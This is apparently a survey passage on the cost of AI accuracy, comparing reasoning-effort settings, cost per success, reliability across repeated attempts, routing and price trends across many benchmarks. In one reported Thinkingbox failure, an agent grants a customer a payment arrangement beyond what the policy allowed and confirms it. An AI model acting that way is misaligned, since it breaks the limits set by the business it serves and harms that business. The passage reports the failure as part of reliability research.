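*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed AI agents that operate a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Timing runs from when the agent receives its instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit. To save time, the team selected 26 to 52 representative tasks from each of four benchmarks. OSWorld has mostly short tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet column, while OSWorld2 and CUA-World have long ones. MyPCBench tests personalized computer use.

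The table gives GPT-6 Astra's average score, time and cost per task, with partial credit included in the score:

| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, 50 tasks | 90.8%, 90 s, $0.53 | 89.6%, 90 s, $0.60 | 89.6%, 101 s, $0.64 | 91.6%, 127 s, $0.71 |
| OSWorld2, 52 tasks | 68.2%, 904 s, $6.34 | 67.2%, 828 s, $6.52 | 75.0%, 914 s, $7.39 | 76.9%, 1,237 s, $8.18 |
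| MyPCBench, 38 tasks | 89.9%, 514 s, $4.57 | 88.3%, 495 s, $4.33 | 88.6%, 568 s, $4.81 | 93.6%, 619 s, $4.81 |
| CUA-World, 26 tasks | 90.3%, 807 s, $9.29 | 86.7%, 810 s, $8.42 | 94.2%, 1,108 s, $11.11 | 93.0%, 1,515 s, $15.06 |

On OSWorld, the best and worst effort settings differ by two points, the value of a single task. The low-effort score is an average of five runs, four at 91.6% and one at 87.6%, so repeating the same setting changed the score more than raising the effort did. Xhigh effort cost a third more than low effort and took 42% longer, with no detectable gain in score.

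Higher effort looks more useful on OSWorld2. Going from medium to high added 7.8 points, equivalent to about four tasks, but cost 13% more and took 10% longer. Going from high to xhigh added the equivalent of one more task and took 35% longer. Aggarwal and colleagues report repeated runs only for OSWorld, so it is unclear how much of either gain would recur.

Low effort scored higher than medium on all four benchmarks, but by less than one task on each. The drop from high to xhigh on CUA-World is also less than one task. None of these differences is good evidence that more reasoning made the model worse.

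### When more reasoning costs less

The cost of running an agent depends on input tokens as well as output tokens, since each call to the model includes screenshots and a record of earlier actions. On OSWorld2, GPT-6 Astra produced 80% more output tokens at xhigh effort than at low, but the cost per task was only 29% higher.

More reasoning can reduce cost if it saves enough model calls. At low effort, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote about 1,600 tokens per OSWorld task and used 56 calls. At medium effort, it wrote 4,100 tokens and used 33 calls. Its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%, while time fell from 492 to 268 seconds and cost fell from $1.40 to $0.59. At low effort, the model often repeated actions that had already failed, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations. High effort raised the score by only two more points and cost $0.81.

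In such a task, a setting above the lowest can therefore cost the least. This doesn't apply to a single question, where a longer chain of thought can't save any later calls.

### The price of an added point

Three models on OSWorld2 show how much the marginal cost can vary. The last column divides the extra cost per task by the points gained over the setting in the row above:

| Model | Effort | Score | Tokens written | Cost per task | Extra cost per added point |
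|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 68.2% | 10,200 | $6.34 | |
| | Medium | 67.2% | 11,400 | $6.52 | No gain |
| | High | 75.0% | 14,100 | $7.39 | $0.11 |
| | Xhigh | 76.9% | 18,300 | $8.18 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 35.3% | 19,800 | $1.88 | |
| | Medium | 59.9% | 49,500 | $2.92 | $0.04 |
| | High | 60.2% | 72,100 | $5.02 | $7 or more |
| Kimi K3 | Low | 19.2% | 21,900 | $2.09 | |
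| | High | 22.6% | 81,500 | $4.52 | $0.71 |
| | Max | 28.5% | 123,600 | $5.63 | $0.19 |

In each of these curves, the gain per doubling of tokens changes with the effort setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained about 19 points per doubling between low and medium, but less than one above medium. GPT-6 Astra gained about 25 points per doubling between medium and high, but only about 5 above high. Kimi K3's gain increased instead, from about 2 points per doubling to about 10.

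Only Gemini's first gain, about 13 tasks, is large enough to establish much about a curve on its own. Kimi's last gain is about three tasks, but the model also gained more in its last step on OSWorld, from 79.6% to 89.6%, which makes the upward bend somewhat more believable. Kimi's highest setting may not be high enough to reach the flat part of the curve.

On some benchmarks, higher effort settings hardly raise a model's score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has five settings, and between the lowest and the highest, its output on OSWorld2 more than tripled while its score fell from 34.0% to 32.2%.

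How a model's score changes with effort also depends on the program that connects it to the computer. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked on OSWorld through OpenAI's programming interface, it scored 61.8% at low effort, 75.6% at medium and 81.6% at high. Through OpenAI's Codex agent, it scored 75.6% at low, 67.6% at medium, 79.6% at high and 77.6% at xhigh. The best setting for one combination of model, software and tasks may therefore not be the best for another.

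### Choosing the meaning of a word

A larger test comes from a much simpler task. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave models a sentence with one marked word and a list of its meanings from the dictionary WordNet. The model had to pick the right one. Three lexicographers had corrected the most doubtful of the existing answers, leaving 4,861 items. These are the accuracies at each level, in percent:

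| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Change from lowest to highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 77.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 | – | +7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 94.6 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.7 | – | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.9 | – | +0.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 92.9 | – | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | −0.4 |

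The weakest model gained most, and nearly all of its improvement came between low and medium effort. The stronger models had little left to gain. The remaining errors may also be hard to fix with more reasoning, because even the lexicographers often disagreed about the difficult items.

GPT-5.5 cost $5,040 per million items at low effort, $6,077 at medium, $7,718 at high and $10,700 at xhigh. Going from low to xhigh raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and added $5,660 to the cost. On a million items, that would be 6,000 more right answers at about 94 cents each, compared with half a cent per item at low effort.

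If this curve were straight on a logarithmic cost axis, it would pass through 95.15% at medium effort and 95.34% at high. The measured values are within 0.15 points of those figures, but a flat line fits them almost as well. At the straight line's slope, raising accuracy by one percentage point would multiply the cost by about 3.5.

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's accuracy at xhigh runs from 95.0% to 96.2%. Comparing two settings on the same items is more precise than comparing two such intervals, because the difficulty of the items cancels out. Philippov and colleagues made such a comparison and found that shuffling the order of the meanings lowered Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by 0.76 points, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.30. This suggests that changes much smaller than half a point are hard to detect with this test.

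By that rough standard, the gains of GPT-5 Nano, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 Mini are probably real, and GPT-5.5's is borderline. The losses are too small to distinguish from chance. Philippov and colleagues write that higher effort lowered Grok 4.3's accuracy, but the drop of 0.2 points is only about ten items. Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 19 items. Its scores never rose with effort, but that could also be chance.

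### Gain per multiple of tokens

Wani and colleagues, a team at Lenovo, combined 151 evaluations on seven benchmarks, with most of the data coming from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Their Token Economy Score compares a reasoning model with one that doesn't reason:

score = accuracy gain in points / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without).

A gain of five points for five times the tokens gives a score of 1, which they treat as the break-even point. They acknowledge that this is a convention, since a point may be worth more in one application than in another. The same formula can compare two effort levels, with the lower one as the baseline. The token multiples here follow from their other two figures, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions:

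| Model and benchmark | Levels | Change in points | Tokens multiplied by about | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | High to xhigh | +0.3 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | High to xhigh | +1.3 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | Medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | Medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 2.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 3.3 | −0.15 |
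| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to max | −1.7 | 2.7 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | High to max | +2.4 | 1.6 | 1.53 |

Five of the seven increases in effort have a marginal score below 1. Wani and colleagues find that reasoning is most worthwhile on tasks whose steps depend on earlier steps, such as competition mathematics, and least worthwhile on tasks that mostly test knowledge. The results in the table fit this pattern only loosely. For instance, the gain on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, is less than one question out of 30.

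They also report that the score against the baseline without reasoning fell in every model family as effort rose. Part of this decline comes from the formula itself. If every doubling of tokens added g points, the score after k doublings would be kg/2ᵏ, which is 0.5g after one or two doublings, 0.38g after three and 0.25g after four. A falling score therefore doesn't show that a curve flattens on a logarithmic axis. The marginal score avoids this problem because it would be the same for every doubling.

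### Falls at the highest setting

Wani and colleagues interpret the two losses in their table as signs of overthinking, but they give no error bars. DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss of 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond amounts to between three and four of the 198 questions. With one run at each setting, a net loss of four questions would not be statistically significant even if no other answer had changed. The scores may be averages of several runs, which would reduce the noise, but they would still cover only 198 questions. The loss on LiveCodeBench is even smaller.

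Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on OSWorld fell from 91.6% at low and medium effort to 87.6% at high. The drop may be due to chance, since it amounts to two tasks, the same as the gap between two of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a single setting. The increase in cost per task, from $0.11 at low effort to $0.35 at high, is much less doubtful.

In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 44.4% on Frontier-Bench at xhigh effort and 43.3% at max, crediting the figures to Anthropic's launch post. If the results at the two settings were independent, this 1.1-point difference would need about 16,000 attempts at each setting to be statistically significant. Using the same tasks at both settings would lower that number, but a benchmark of a few hundred tasks would probably still be too small. The figures are better evidence that max added nothing than that it did harm.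 Kaliaperumal also mentions a peak near medium effort on a coding benchmark, but that comes from other people's analysis of an Anthropic chart.

Anthropic advises Claude Fable 5.2 users to start at high effort, which it says provides most of the gain in capability. It describes the gains above that level as uneven and task-dependent, and says max costs more than xhigh, often for only a small improvement. Anthropic gives no scores to support this advice and tells users to test the levels on their own work. OpenAI likewise recommends xhigh only when a user's own tests show a clear benefit.

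## The cost of a correct answer across models

A user can raise the effort setting or switch to a stronger model to get more accuracy, or do the reverse to save money. Comparing these options requires both the price of an attempt and how often it fails, because cheaper attempts fail more often.

If the buyer can recognize a failure and try again, what matters is the cost per success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as

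cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success.

A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, provided the attempts are independent. If the buyer can't tell right answers from wrong ones, retrying doesn't help, and the figure that matters is the price of the cheapest option that is accurate enough.

Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, while another costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. The $1 model costs $2 per success and the $3 model $3.33, so a buyer who can check answers should choose the $1 model. If the buyer runs it up to four times and stops at the first success, it costs $1.88 on average and succeeds 94% of the time, which is cheaper and more accurate than a single attempt by the $3 model. But a buyer who needs 80% accuracy and can't check answers has to use the $3 model. Majority voting wouldn't help the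 $1 model on a two-answer question, because it is right only half the time.

### Questions that retries rarely solve

This calculation gives every question the same chance of success, while *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each question its own. If the $1 model solves half of its questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its average success rate is still 50%. But retrying until every question is solved costs $1.05 per easy question and $20 per hard one, for an average of $10.53 instead of $2.

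The share of questions still unsolved after k attempts often falls only as k^(−α), where α is smaller when nearly impossible questions are more common. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share always takes four times as many attempts.

If a model never solves a question, its cost per success is infinite, so Erol and colleagues include a human expert among the options and take the cheapest option for each question. Adding two-digit numbers cost about $0.00005 per problem with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 400 times more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On AIME 2024, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama and $2.85 with o1, presumably because someone with only Llama would leave most of those problems to the expert. Both models are now old, but the results show why the cheapest model depends on the task.

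### Waiting, checking and mistakes

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put time and mistakes into the same sum as the bill. For a buyer who accepts the first answer, the expected total is

C + vt + E(1 − p),

where C is the cost of the attempt, t is the time it takes, v is the value of a unit of time, and E is the loss from a wrong answer. If time doesn't matter, the example gives 1 + 0.5E for the $1 model and 3 + 0.1E for the $3 model. The two are equal when a mistake costs $5. If the $3 model also takes two minutes longer and each minute is worth $1, the break-even point rises to $10.

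Time can also favour the stronger model, because a buyer who retries has to wait for and check every attempt. If that costs w dollars per attempt, the cost per success is (1 + w)/0.5 for the $1 model and (3 + w)/0.9 for the $3 model. These are equal when w is $1.50, which is a minute and a half of work for a person paid $60 an hour. If each attempt takes longer than that, the $3 model is cheaper per success.

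Zellinger and Thomson compared six models on hard questions from MATH. If time was treated as free, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01. Valuing time at $10 a minute raised that threshold to $10. They estimate from malpractice payouts that a mistaken medical diagnosis costs about $333, a figure that leaves out most of the harm to patients. They conclude that people who automate important work should usually choose the most powerful model. The prices date from 2025, but lower prices would strengthen the argument, because choosing a weak model would save less while a mistake would cost the same.

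### Fewer tokens at a higher price

Stronger models often need fewer tokens for the same task. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times with each of two agent programs. They measured a task's difficulty as one minus the average score across all its runs. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, used fewer tokens than the other five at every level of difficulty. They used 42% as many on the easiest tasks and 61 to 86% as many on the harder half. On easy tasks, the weaker models misunderstood instructions, repeated tool calls and checked their work more than necessary.

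The strong models nevertheless cost two to three times as much per trial as the five weaker models. On the easiest tasks, they must therefore have cost roughly five to seven times as much per token. A strong model is cheaper per success only if its success rate is more than two to three times as high, which is impossible on tasks that the weaker models solve more than half the time. The strong models' lead in score was largest at medium difficulty and small on the easiest and hardest tasks.

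A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per correct answer if it generates much more text. In *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.5% of problems with an average of 116,200 tokens, while the larger Qwen3.5-397B solved 67.5% with an average of 26,200. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with 39,000 for the large one. It would be cheaper per correct answer only if its price per token were less than about a fourteenth of the large model's.

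Shi and colleagues also selected 82 especially hard tasks, which they call Harbor-Index. The table gives results from one run by each of five models. The last column divides the cost of the run by the number of tasks solved:

| Model and agent program | Tasks solved | Cost of the run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 23 | $178 | $7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 17 | $269 | $15.82 |
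| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 11 | $74 | $6.73 |
| Kimi K2.6, Terminus-2 | 7 | $33 | $4.71 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro, Terminus-2 | 2 | $4 | $2.00 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro has the lowest cost per solved task, at $2, but it solved only two of the 82 tasks. That figure does not indicate what solving the other 80 would cost, and retries might never solve some of them. Cost per success is a fair basis for choosing between models only on tasks that all of them can solve.

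The cost of a correct answer also depends on the agent program. With Claude Code, Kimi K2.6 solved five tasks for $191, or about $38 each. Shi and colleagues warn that this setup may have inflated the cost by making little use of discounted cached input.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An agent that changes a company's records can fail without anyone noticing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated user and uses the company's tools, and a program then checks the final state of the database. In one failed run, a customer had already received the two payment arrangements that the policy allowed in a year. The agent looked this up but still granted a third and confirmed it to the customer. No tool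 returned an error, so a company would not have known to try again.

Eighteen models made 20 attempts at each task, and the database was reset before every attempt. The researchers estimated costs from token counts and the lowest suitable prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. These are the results for four of them, with the cost per attempt calculated from the totals:

| Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Total cost per such task |
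|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | $0.079 | $0.127 | 82 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | $0.086 | $0.131 | 128 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | $0.170 | $0.291 | 231 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | $0.316 | $0.475 | 241 | $13.30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of the 18 models by cost per success but third by cost per task solved every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by cost per success and second by cost per task solved every time.

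The rankings differ because a model with a high success rate on a task can still be unlikely to solve it 20 times in a row. A model that solves a task 90% of the time has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of solving it in all 20 attempts. At 99%, the chance is 82%. Models therefore score higher on this measure when they solve many tasks almost every time.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its attempts overall. It solved 231 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts and succeeded in only 23% of its attempts at the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82 tasks every time and succeeded in 55% of its attempts at the rest. If Astra had the same 58.3% chance on every task, it would almost certainly not have solved any of them every time. Retries probably help Sol more, if there is a way to detect its failures. Astra is slightly less accurate on average, but its failures are easier to predict. A company could use trial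 runs to find the tasks that Astra handles reliably and give the others to another model or a person.

The last column is the cost of the whole 20-attempt test divided by the number of tasks solved every time, so it isn't the price of one reliable completion. The figures also depend on the prices used. OpenAI's own prices for Sol and Astra in September 2026 were twice those in the study. At OpenAI's prices, Astra's figure would be $14.90 and Sol's $19.50, both higher than Claude Opus 5's figure in the table.

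### Sending questions to different models

A buyer can use a cheap model or a low effort setting for easy questions and pay more only for hard ones. A router chooses a model before any model answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor design, describes GPT-5 as sending each request to a fast model or a deeper reasoning model according to the request's complexity and the tools it needs. A cascade sends each question to a small model first, then to a larger one if the small model's answer seems uncertain.

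A cascade that runs the $1 model on every question and sends half of them on to the $3 model costs $2.50 per question. If it sends exactly the questions that the $1 model got wrong, and the $3 model solves 90% of them, accuracy is 95%. If it picks the questions at random, accuracy is 70%. The cascade is useful only if the small model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well.

Zellinger and Thomson found that a large model alone usually beat a cascade, even when a mistake cost only $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which remained the better choice for mistakes costing up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B did comparatively poorly on its own, however.

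Kaliaperumal compared the cost of the three sizes of GPT-5.6. At max effort, the middle model, Terra, cost 2.6 times as much per task as the smallest, Luna, and the largest, Sol, cost 1.9 times as much as Terra. Each step up in size added about four points on an index of general ability. Sol therefore cost about 4.9 times as much as Luna, and a buyer who could safely give Luna 80% of the tasks and Sol the rest would pay 36% of the cost of using Sol for all of them. For every Terra setting, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less.

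Kaliaperumal also compared six models on 14 benchmarks and expressed each score as a percentage of the best model's score on that benchmark. The best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6%. Using whichever of Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored higher on each benchmark gave 100%, so the other four models could not raise the average. Choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best saved only 5% of the cost.

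This is an oracle router. It has access to each question's benchmark and to which model scored best on that benchmark, whereas a real router has only the question. But the oracle uses one model for a whole benchmark, so a router that could recognize the easy questions within a benchmark might save much more than 5%.

### How the price of a fixed accuracy has changed

Changes in the price per token and in the number of tokens per task can offset each other. If the price per token falls by a factor of 40 but the model uses five times as many tokens, the cost per task falls by a factor of only eight.

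Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the price per token of models that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models that matched GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 per year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the extra tokens that reasoning models write. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a set of mock AIME problems. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, from 2.4 to 11.5 on GPQA and from 5.3 to 25.9 on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's partly because their method counts tokens, and partly because their data cover a later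 period and more models.

The decline was also uneven. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but by a factor of only 1.7 for the lowest. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between providers, the team attributes a factor of about three a year to better models and methods.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more. GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the run constant.

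For more recent models, price per token can be a poor guide to cost per task. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched in September at 2.5 times the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol. At max effort, however, Astra cost only about 60% more per task on the company's Intelligence Index because it used fewer tokens, and it scored six points higher. Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score with 27,000 output tokens per task instead of 78,000, at a cost of $3.26 instead of $7.63.
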